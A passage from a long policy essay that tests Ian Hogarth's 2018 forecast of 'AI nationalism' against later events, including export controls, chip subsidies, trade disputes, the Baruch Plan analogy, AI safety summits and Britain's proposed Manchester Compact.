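Many of the restrictions Hogarth expected have arrived in some form, but they might have arrived without AI. When he published, the United States was already in a trade dispute with China that covered far more than technology. Two years later a pandemic disrupted supplies across the economy, and governments that had long left industry to the market began subsidising it again. If these events explain the new laws, Hogarth predicted the policies correctly but was wrong about what would cause them.

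### Did machine learning cause the protectionism?

The trade dispute best explains the earliest measures. In August 2017, according to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), American trade officials opened an investigation into Chinese policies that pushed foreign companies to hand over technology. The following January the US government announced tariffs on imported washing machines and solar panels. American companies had complained about the Chinese policies for years, so although the investigation began a month after China published its AI plan, the plan may not have prompted it. Competition over AI also doesn't explain the tariff on washing machines.

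American worries about Chinese computing are older too. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites a 2015 decision to block exports of technology for a Chinese supercomputer that officials linked to nuclear weapons research. *Contested globalization* notes that ZTE and Huawei had become important high-tech competitors by the time American officials accused them of breaking sanctions on Iran. Huawei's strength was in phones and 5G networks, so its rise would have alarmed American officials even without AlphaGo's victory.

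The pandemic is harder to separate from AI, because governments sometimes dealt with both at once. In June 2020 British ministers announced that they would intervene in takeovers that threatened the response to a health emergency, and the same package lowered the merger thresholds for AI companies. France also lowered its threshold for reviewing stakes in listed companies in 2020, as an emergency measure to protect firms whose share prices had collapsed. The lower threshold has been permanent since 2024.

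The return of industrial policy explains much of the public money for chips. In the summer of 2022, after shortages stopped production at car plants, Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. Within days Congress also approved large subsidies for electric cars and clean energy. Amba Kak and Sarah West, in the AI Now Institute's collection, point out that AI was only one of several industries the CHIPS Act would help, and that ChatGPT renewed momentum for the policy the following spring.

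If AI prompted governments to act, we would expect them to have singled it out, acted after advances in AI, and treated it more strictly than industries that AI barely affects. The evidence from the main measures is mixed.

| Measure | Date | Does it single out AI? | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| American investigation of Chinese technology policies | August 2017 | No | Complaints about forced technology transfer |
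| American tariffs on washing machines and solar panels | January 2018 | No | Protection of American factories |
| Huawei added to the Entity List | May 2019 | No | Officially Iran sanctions; also fear of its lead in 5G |
| Lower British merger thresholds | July 2020 | Yes, with two other fields | Security, during a pandemic |
| CHIPS Act | August 2022 | No | Chip shortages and reliance on Taiwan |
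| First broad American chip rule | October 2022 | Yes, with supercomputing | Military uses of AI |
| Limits on American investment in China | August 2023 | Yes, with chips and quantum technology | Military uses of AI |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's two models | June 2026 | Yes | Officially, security risks from the models |

AI appears to have become part of an existing conflict and then to have made up a growing share of it. The 2022 chip rule is the best evidence for Hogarth's forecast. Officials set its limits by how fast chips do the arithmetic used in AI, and they issued it almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, so they weren't reacting to the public excitement. The idea had come from people who were thinking about AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, recommended in March 2021 working with the Netherlands and Japan to keep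 advanced chipmaking machines from China. The trade dispute by itself would probably have produced more tariffs and more cases like Huawei's, but not a performance threshold for AI chips.

Labels are an imperfect guide to whether AI motivated a policy, though. Susannah Glickman argues in the AI Now collection that the promises of AI have long been used to justify spending on more mundane improvements in chips. A ministry that wants money for a factory has an incentive to mention AI in its application, which makes AI look like the cause of spending that would have happened anyway. AI's influence can also be hard to see in older laws. FIRRMA, for example, hardly mentions AI but covers many AI companies.

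The early public spending is easier to attribute to AI than the early restrictions are. South Korea announced its research funding two days after AlphaGo's victory, and Hogarth noted that the Chinese army held workshops on what the match meant for military command. But a government could respond to a Go match by funding laboratories without also blocking takeovers, so these reactions don't show that AI caused the restrictions.

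### Who moved first

Companies led on investment. Hogarth's timeline puts the American government's spending on unclassified AI research at $1.2 billion in 2016, about a twentieth of what McKinsey estimated the largest technology companies had spent that year. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) puts the federal figure at $2.45 billion in 2021 and an estimated $3.1 billion in 2024. That is steady growth for a research budget, but far short of a mobilisation, and the companies' spending grew much faster.

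Private companies also led states on models. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Abu Dhabi's first Falcon models followed in 2023, and the Swiss public model came almost three years after ChatGPT. Even in China, where the state had a plan early, officials assigned fields to established companies, including medical imaging to Tencent and self-driving cars to Baidu, but the company that eventually stood out was DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund and was not one of their picks.

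For data centres, the lead is more evenly split between states and companies. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release raised interest in such sites, China approved a national scheme to build computing hubs in its western provinces, where power is cheap. In the United States, companies moved first. In January 2025 President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The companies were to raise the money, and construction of the first site, in Texas, had begun the year before.

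States had done more beforehand than this order of events suggests. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987. Hogarth cited the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that states usually pay for the risky early research that companies later turn into products. He also noticed that Google and other companies had begun to fund such research themselves, which is one reason they could move without waiting for governments.

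Companies decide how fast to build AI, but governments increasingly decide who may buy, invest or take part, because only states can forbid these things. No company would have cut China off from Nvidia's best chips, and Nvidia lobbied against it. Hogarth predicted this government control, but he also expected states to take over decisions about how fast to build, as they had with the atomic bomb.

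### Did rivalry between states speed AI up?

The computing power used to train leading AI models grew at a similar pace before and after states became involved, at least on the figures to 2024. Epoch AI estimated that year that it had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, a period that includes years when few ministers knew about machine learning. This is evidence against states having made a large difference to the pace of AI, but not proof, because growth might have slowed without their rivalry.

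The evidence for commercial competition is clearer. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The company announced its own chatbot in February 2023 and merged its two main AI groups that April. Google and OpenAI are both Californian companies, so national rivalry can't explain these moves.

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is a more ambiguous case. Sam Altman welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Politicians immediately described the episode as a national challenge because DeepSeek was Chinese. But R1 was also cheap enough to threaten OpenAI's prices, and a French company that released the same model would probably have had much the same effect on OpenAI's timetable.

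Rivalry can also speed up AI less directly, by making governments reluctant to regulate. Max von Thun argues in the AI Now collection that the wish to promote European champions led some policymakers to undermine rules in the EU's AI Act. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance told other governments to worry less about AI's risks and more about its opportunities. Developers with fewer rules to follow can release models sooner, although nobody has measured by how much.

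Other state measures slow people down. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) found in *Technological Decoupling?* that Chinese firms produced fewer and worse patents after the United States restricted their access to technology, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. Firms that were already strong innovators lost less. Aaronson cites an earlier version of the study as finding that innovation fell in both countries. Patents are a rough measure of progress in AI, where much of the important work is never patented. Still, the study matters for Hogarth's claim that a race would bring in more money, because here the race also reduced collaboration.

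The result for strong firms may explain why other evidence seems to point the opposite way. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025), from a Washington think tank generally sympathetic to the technology industry, argues that controls spurred Huawei to innovate. Huawei was among the companies sanctions were least likely to stop, because it had a huge research budget and a government determined to save it, protections that a small Chinese firm dependent on an American partner lacked.

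In April 2023, Hogarth's *Financial Times* essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" described a few private companies competing to build AGI without knowing how to make it safe. In 2018 he had expected states to accelerate AI development, but he now wanted governments to step in and slow it down, and within months he was working for one.

Hogarth's claim that the race would speed up AI therefore remains open. Rivalry between companies clearly sped it up. Rivalry between states has probably done so somewhat by loosening regulation, but export controls have held back at least one side, and there is no good way to measure the net effect. A government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be a fairer test, but no state has started one.

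### Rhetoric about a race

Some critics object mainly to the way people talk about AI policies. In *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, a 2021 essay published under the name Kerry Mackereth, McInerney uses Hogarth's phrase for the idea that the country that wins at AI will dominate all others economically, politically and militarily. Her main example is the National Security Commission, which wrote that America must win the competition and described it as one of values as well as technology.

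McInerney argues that a contest over who has the best technology carries a colonial history, because European colonisers treated machines as proof of their superiority and ranked other peoples by whether they had them. In her view, AI makes this worse because racists have also used ideas about intelligence to rank people. She also argues that compromise looks impossible if the conflict is between civilisations rather than governments, because a civilisation can't change what it is the way a government can change its policies. She thinks American fear of Chinese AI draws on the "Yellow Peril", an old Western image of Asian people as a threatening mass, and on the related stereotype of Asian workers as machine-like.

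She condemns the Chinese government's persecution of Uyghurs and says she isn't defending the government. She argues that its critics should avoid treating the state, the people and the civilisation as one thing.

Supporters of a tough line can reply that they are responding to what the Chinese state does. The United States also restricts chips for Russia, and it approved chip sales to Gulf monarchies. These facts count against McInerney's strongest claim, that the race is fundamentally about racial and civilisational superiority. But Americans' fear of Japanese technology in the 1980s supports her, because Japan was a democracy and an ally, so the military argument hardly applied. Individuals have been affected too. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecuted several scientists of Chinese descent in cases that later collapsed. Officials ended it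 partly because it had created a perception of bias.

### Who gains from industrial policy

The AI Now Institute objects that public money meant to build national strength ends up strengthening a few large companies, most of them American. It argues that a government that wants to give researchers computing power must either rent it from a cloud company or buy chips from Nvidia, so the money goes to a concentrated industry either way.

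The collection includes examples of this process from America, India and Britain. The pilot of America's National AI Research Resource, set up to give academics the computing power they lack, invites AI companies to donate resources alongside government supercomputers. The donors gain a generation of researchers who learned on their systems. In India, the state built shared data platforms and companies built profitable businesses on them, while the public carries much of the risk. Matt Davies worries that Britain's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce Hogarth led, could end up providing voluntary services to big developers.

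AI Now also asks why AI should get the money at all. A government that buys educational software may have less for school lunches, and governments seldom make that comparison in their national strategies.

This criticism has held up well on computing, since Nvidia supplies about half of the national AI projects that governments have started. It is less convincing as a general rule. Switzerland spent public money on a model that anyone can use and inspect, though the model also ran on Nvidia's chips. If a government takes AI Now's advice and spends nothing, its hospitals and schools will still buy AI from the same companies, with even less influence over the terms.

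### Foreign companies and trade law

Aaronson argues that some AI policies are unfair to other countries. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to discriminate among one another's products or treat imports worse than domestic goods, and she thinks these policies break the spirit of those promises and possibly the letter. The EU, for example, reserves time in its "AI factories" for European organisations, and about seventeen Chinese cities have offered start-ups vouchers for computing time. She accepts that governments didn't design such schemes to distort trade, but says they may have that effect if they shut foreigners out.

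Aaronson is much harder on the United States. She calls its policies "beggar-thy-neighbour", the economist Joan Robinson's 1930s term for policies that benefit one country at the expense of the rest. Washington has tried to deny China chips and capital, and since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' personal data. Aaronson can't think of another case in which one country withheld so many ingredients of a single product. China has responded with similar measures, and in 2022 it directed state companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027.

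She expects damage outside China too. If fewer foreign companies can compete, American giants may become lazy and raise prices. Developing countries may resent paying for AI from governments that make it harder for them to build their own. She also finds it inconsistent that America sells to Saudi Arabia what it refuses to sell to China, since both are authoritarian.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. Aaronson admits that studies disagree about whether foreign competition raises or lowers innovation at home. The comparison with Saudi Arabia depends on the controls being about authoritarianism, but American officials justify them by military risk, and Saudi Arabia isn't preparing for a possible war with the United States over Taiwan. Aaronson also notes that most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies, which limits how far the harm has spread.

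Trade law offers little help. Agreements let governments break their rules to protect national security, and when China complained to the WTO about the chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that its national security was not for the WTO to judge. The WTO's appeals court has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocks appointments. So Aaronson's argument is mostly a warning about lost trust.

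### How sanctions cost American companies influence

The most precise evidence of a policy backfiring comes from technical standards for mobile networks. Telecoms companies agree these standards in a body called 3GPP, where each tries to get its own proposals accepted. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American engineers risked making an illegal export if they explained an unpublished design at a meeting that included Huawei's staff. ITIF (2020) complained that this hurt only American companies, because they had to hold back while Huawei could go on presenting its ideas.

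Chen (2023) tested this in *The Ripple Effects of Technology Outflow Restrictions on an International Ecosystem* and found that American companies' influence on 3GPP standards fell relative to Huawei's. Qingqing Chen and Hong Yu Xiao later argued that companies need to discuss their ideas to build support for them, because the knowledge a standard needs is spread across many companies and nobody knows at the start which design will win. American companies suffered most when their technology had to fit closely with Huawei's, when work on a standard was at an early stage, and when their proposals were most novel.

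Some of the lost influence went to third countries. In *Who steps into the void?*, Chen tracked proposals from 67 companies that were neither American nor Huawei, across 535 meetings. The companies that gained influence had technology that could replace one side's, or had good connections to both sides and could carry information between them. Chen's dissertation also describes "huddling", in which companies responded to the political risk by working more with partners from their own country.

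This result is careful but narrow. It is weak evidence about AI models, because a chatbot can succeed without any competitor's consent, while a mobile network fails unless everyone uses the same standard. It is more relevant to the second action on Hogarth's list, helping to set standards, because it shows that one nationalist policy can defeat another. The problem was also partly fixable, since in June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to share certain technology with Huawei in standards bodies without a licence. Better drafting a year earlier might have avoided much of the harm.

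American officials see Huawei's presence in these bodies as part of the threat. In a September letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) accused Futurewei, a Huawei affiliate in the United States, of presenting itself as independent while systematically advancing Huawei's aims in these bodies. If the committee is right, it had even more reason to want American engineers to speak in those meetings.

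### The case for controls

The main reply to the critics is that economic cost is the wrong measure. Wired-Gov's *Huawei's ‘Spare Tyre 2.0’ and the Limits of US Sanctions* (2025) points to China's policy of "military–civil fusion", under which civilian technology is meant to serve the armed forces too. Chips are essential to AI, drones and missiles, and a government that expects to face those weapons can reasonably accept some lost sales. ITIF estimates that American firms lost more than $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024, or about $8 billion a year, which is roughly what the United States spends on defence every three days.

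The sanctions did hurt Huawei. Elsas-Nicolle, Li and Verboven's *Who Bears the Costs of Technology Sanctions?* studied smartphone sales in markets that included Europe, where Huawei had lost Google's apps and access to 5G chips. It found that the restrictions substantially reduced both Huawei's sales and its prices. ITIF is right that the United States failed to kill Huawei, if that was ever the aim, but for several years the policy did delay the company and take away its foreign customers.

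Phone sales are a poor guide to military power, however, and the security case is much stronger for some controls than for others. It is strong for advanced AI chips, weak for a rule that kept American engineers from speaking in standards meetings, and very weak for washing machines. Aaronson and the security officials would disagree much less if governments had to say which military danger each restriction was meant to reduce.

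### Can a forecast start a race?

One last objection applies to Hogarth's essay itself. McInerney draws on a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned that talk of a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety, reduce trust between rivals, and might even lead to attacks on a competitor's researchers. These harms don't require a real race to be underway, because each government will race if it believes the other is racing.

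Hogarth's favourite precedent shows how this can happen. Leo Szilard and his colleagues urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany never came close to building one, and the Americans continued their own programme after they learned this.

Hogarth anticipated part of the complaint. He wrote that predicting something is different from thinking it good, and he called nationalism dangerous. He was not endorsing a race, but a prediction can help bring about what it describes even if its author hopes it won't. He also went beyond prediction by urging Britain to protect and invest in its own companies. He defended this by arguing that stronger small countries would later have more say in making AI a global public good.

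Hogarth probably did not start the competition between the two main rivals, which was already under way when he wrote. He may have had more influence on Britain, the country he was trying to persuade. Matt Clifford, an early admirer of the essay, wrote the British government's 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan, which proposed the Sovereign AI Unit.

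## The international cooperation that was meant to follow

Hogarth expected AI nationalism to be a phase. In the long run he wanted AI to become a global public good, "like GPS, HTTP, TCP/IP, or the English language". He thought a non-profit organisation, "some kind of cross between Wikipedia, and The UN", should run it on behalf of all countries. He thought it naive to expect this soon, because states and companies had too much to gain from competing and international institutions were weak.

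### What kind of public good?

Economists call something a public good if it is hard to stop people from using it and one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. HTTP, the set of rules that browsers use to fetch web pages, meets both conditions. The trained weights of an AI model nearly meet them once a developer publishes them, but running the model still takes chips and electricity, which are scarce.

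GPS is a less comforting example than Hogarth probably intended. The American military owns it, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Russia, China and the European Union have their own satellite systems, partly because they did not want to depend on America's.

A global AI laboratory would also need far more money than Wikipedia or the UN, Hogarth's two models for it. The foundation behind Wikipedia spends about $180 million a year, which would have covered Anthropic's computing bill for less than two days in the third quarter of 2026. The UN's regular budget for 2025, about $3.7 billion, would have covered about five weeks. Hogarth did not say who would pay, or who would decide that an AI model was too dangerous to share. Wikipedia and the UN make decisions in opposite ways, since almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, while any of five countries can veto a Security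 Council resolution.

His closest existing example was OpenAI, then a non-profit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns.

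The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and held about 26% of the shares at the time, slightly less than Microsoft. Critics of the conversion had feared that the foundation would have less control. But other countries have no say in how it uses that control, and OpenAI keeps its best models private, so the company now has little in common with either Wikipedia or the UN.

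### Would stronger small states help?

Hogarth thought smaller countries could practise patriotism in Orwell's defensive sense, building national strength without seeking power over others. If Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea built up their own AI industries, he thought, they would have "a credible seat at the table" when governments settled the rules, and AI would be more likely to end up as a public good. He did not explain why their influence would have that effect, but presumably countries that cannot hope to dominate a technology would rather share it.

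Orwell's distinction concerns motives, but other governments mostly see actions. A British law that blocks a Chinese purchase looks much the same from Beijing whether ministers' motives are defensive or ambitious. A country that acquires a national AI champion also has something new to protect. In late 2023 France and Germany, which both had promising AI start-ups, resisted binding rules for the most general models in the EU's AI Act.

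The history of nuclear weapons supports Hogarth only in part. Britain became one of the three original parties to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests because it had built its own bomb. But Ireland, which had no bomb, also influenced arms control by proposing the 1961 UN resolution that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The inference is still mostly untested for AI because the smaller states have not become strong. Chatham House (2026), a London foreign policy institute, describes middle powers struggling with a widening gap in AI capacity while the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation.

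### The Baruch Plan

Hogarth wanted countries to invest in international bodies before the nationalist phase ended. He called for something like the Baruch Plan, "led by organisations like DeepMind and OpenAI".

Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the original plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

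The plan failed largely over the order of these steps. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls later, which meant the Americans would disarm without any way to check whether anyone else was building a bomb. Baruch's plan would have sent inspectors into Soviet mines and factories while the Americans still had their bombs. It also required the Soviet Union to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority.

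Neither side did much to reassure the other. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, and Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. At the end of December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan had no chance in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

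Parts of the plan would apply to AI. Advanced chips come from a few factories, so an authority could track them somewhat as Baruch wanted to track uranium. A trained model is much harder to control because it is a file that someone can copy. Putting laboratories in charge, as Hogarth suggested, would not have solved Baruch's problem, since a company can't give up a government's veto or open another country's data centres to inspection.

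Hogarth's 2023 *Financial Times* essay came closer to the 1946 plan. It proposed an "island", a single highly secure facility where researchers would try to build the most powerful AI systems, and it would be illegal to try anywhere else. The 1946 offer came from the United States, which then had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The United States now leads in AI, but it has rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" over the technology, the Deccan Herald reported when India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact in November 2025.

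Nuclear cooperation eventually followed nuclear rivalry. Governments agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 22 years after Baruch's speech and six years after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers. Chatham House thinks AI may follow a similar course. It considers coordination close to impossible for now and advises governments to prepare for a crisis that might make it possible.

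### Hogarth in government

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government chose Hogarth to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, set up to study the safety of the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Ministers gave it an initial £100 million and modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

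Hogarth had to give up investments that overlapped with the work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* shows that he sold his shares in Anthropic and two other AI companies at their June 2023 value, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment. The sale cost him a large gain, as investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in mid-2023 and $380 billion in February 2026.

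The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, said the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The register lists 9 December 2025 as the end of Hogarth's last term as chair.

The institute tests models for dangerous abilities, but developers give it access voluntarily. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments wanted to learn how it had tested the model. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with fellow "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain already had AI agreements with Singapore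 and Canada, both listed in the references of ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

This is the best support for Hogarth's idea that a smaller country can gain a say in international decisions about AI. But Britain gained its say by learning to test American companies' models, which cost far less than building a rival company.

### The summits

Sunak also held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the summit a major diplomatic achievement because China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed alongside the United States and the EU. Quartz reported that the summit also produced a deal on testing companies' models before release and an international panel of experts inspired by the UN's climate panel.

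Rivalry limited the cooperation even there. Chinese officials attended both days, but the organisers did not invite them to a meeting on safety and security risks, according to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, asked for AI to be available to the public on open-source terms. His request was closer to Hogarth's idea of AI as a public good than anything the hosts proposed.

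| Agreement | Date | Who agreed | Notable absences | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None among the leading AI powers | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened September 2024 | The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign | China | Binds countries that ratify it, once it is in force |
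| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | The United States and Britain | None |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None among the leading AI powers | None |
| G20 AI Prosperity Compact | September 2026 | The G20, including the United States, China and Russia | None among the leading AI powers | None |

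Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement fits poorly with Hogarth's theory. He had hoped Britain would lead other countries towards a public good, but it sided with the United States against most of them. The government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. This criticism may have been fair, since the statement was vague. The government renamed the institute three days later.

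In Seoul, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish safety plans and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep within limits. No government can enforce that promise as an international commitment.

The Council of Europe convention is the main exception to this pattern of voluntary agreements. It requires governments to make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications. It also exempts national security and lets each government choose how to apply its principles to private companies, which leaves out most of what AI nationalism is about. The EU's AI Act binds companies that sell in Europe, including foreign ones, but it is the law of a bloc whose members already share a parliament and a court.

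### The UN and the G20

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI policy. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence each year but don't tell governments what to do. The Dialogue is open to every member state, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly voted to appoint the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

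These bodies have the universal membership Hogarth wanted, but they can't inspect laboratories or stop releases, and their remit excludes military AI. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, identify two main risks for global AI governance. One is "hollowness", and the other is that competing regimes led by the G7 and by China could split technical standards.

The United States has been more willing to cooperate on terms it wrote itself. On 2 September 2026, G20 members backed *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which presents AI mainly as a source of productivity and growth. The accompanying objectives (G20, 2026) include voluntary exchanges of information about training workers. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that members agreed to be cautious about creating new regulators but still differed over safety and oversight.

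China and Russia both supported the G20 accord, so the United States and its main rival could agree on something. But that same week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI, and singled out Anthropic, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). If Chinese officials see safety rules as a way for the United States to control AI, they will be reluctant to let American or British experts write them.

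### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made a more demanding proposal on 30 November 2026. The day before, the AI Security Institute had warned him in a letter that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed how uncertain this was. Companies were already using AI to build their next models, and the institute could not rule out that AI would eventually build them without people.

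Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
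4. AI serves purposes like science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told a committee of MPs that the experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He called the four principles the start of a conversation, and no other government had signed up to them by early December. The institute was to publish draft international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

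The first guardrail has a precedent. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement without inspections, and neither country had to give up anything it wanted. The third guardrail would require much more of both countries, because independent experts would see how American and Chinese companies build their best models.

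The fourth guardrail may be the hardest for China to accept. Burnham explained it as concentrating powerful models in the hands of good actors, but China's leading developers publish their models' weights, with their government's encouragement. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An agreement without China might therefore keep a dangerous ability from becoming widely available for only about half a year. The guardrail also conflicts with Hogarth's ideal of AI as a public good, since it would restrict the best models to trusted users.

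Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The institute gives Britain some basis for that role, and he has offered its expertise to other countries. But the proposal needs support from both the United States and China (Krasodomski, 2026, *How the UK should push for safer AI*). Britain also has no binding rules of its own to offer as a model, because the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*).

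### Verdict on cooperation

Hogarth's claim that cooperation would follow nationalism had not come true by December 2026, though it still could because he set no deadline. Governments had created institutes, panels and summits that did not exist in 2018, but their rivalry continued, and the same governments still restricted chips, investment and research results.

Rivalry also shaped what the United States and China could agree on. They have signed the same AI declarations only when these required very little of either country. The closest thing to the public good Hogarth had in mind is probably the supply of free Chinese models, which came from companies competing for users and researchers, without any international body. Hogarth may still be right that cooperation will follow rivalry, as the nuclear precedent suggests. But nuclear cooperation became serious when the superpowers accepted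 limits that others could check, and neither the United States nor China has yet offered to let foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories.
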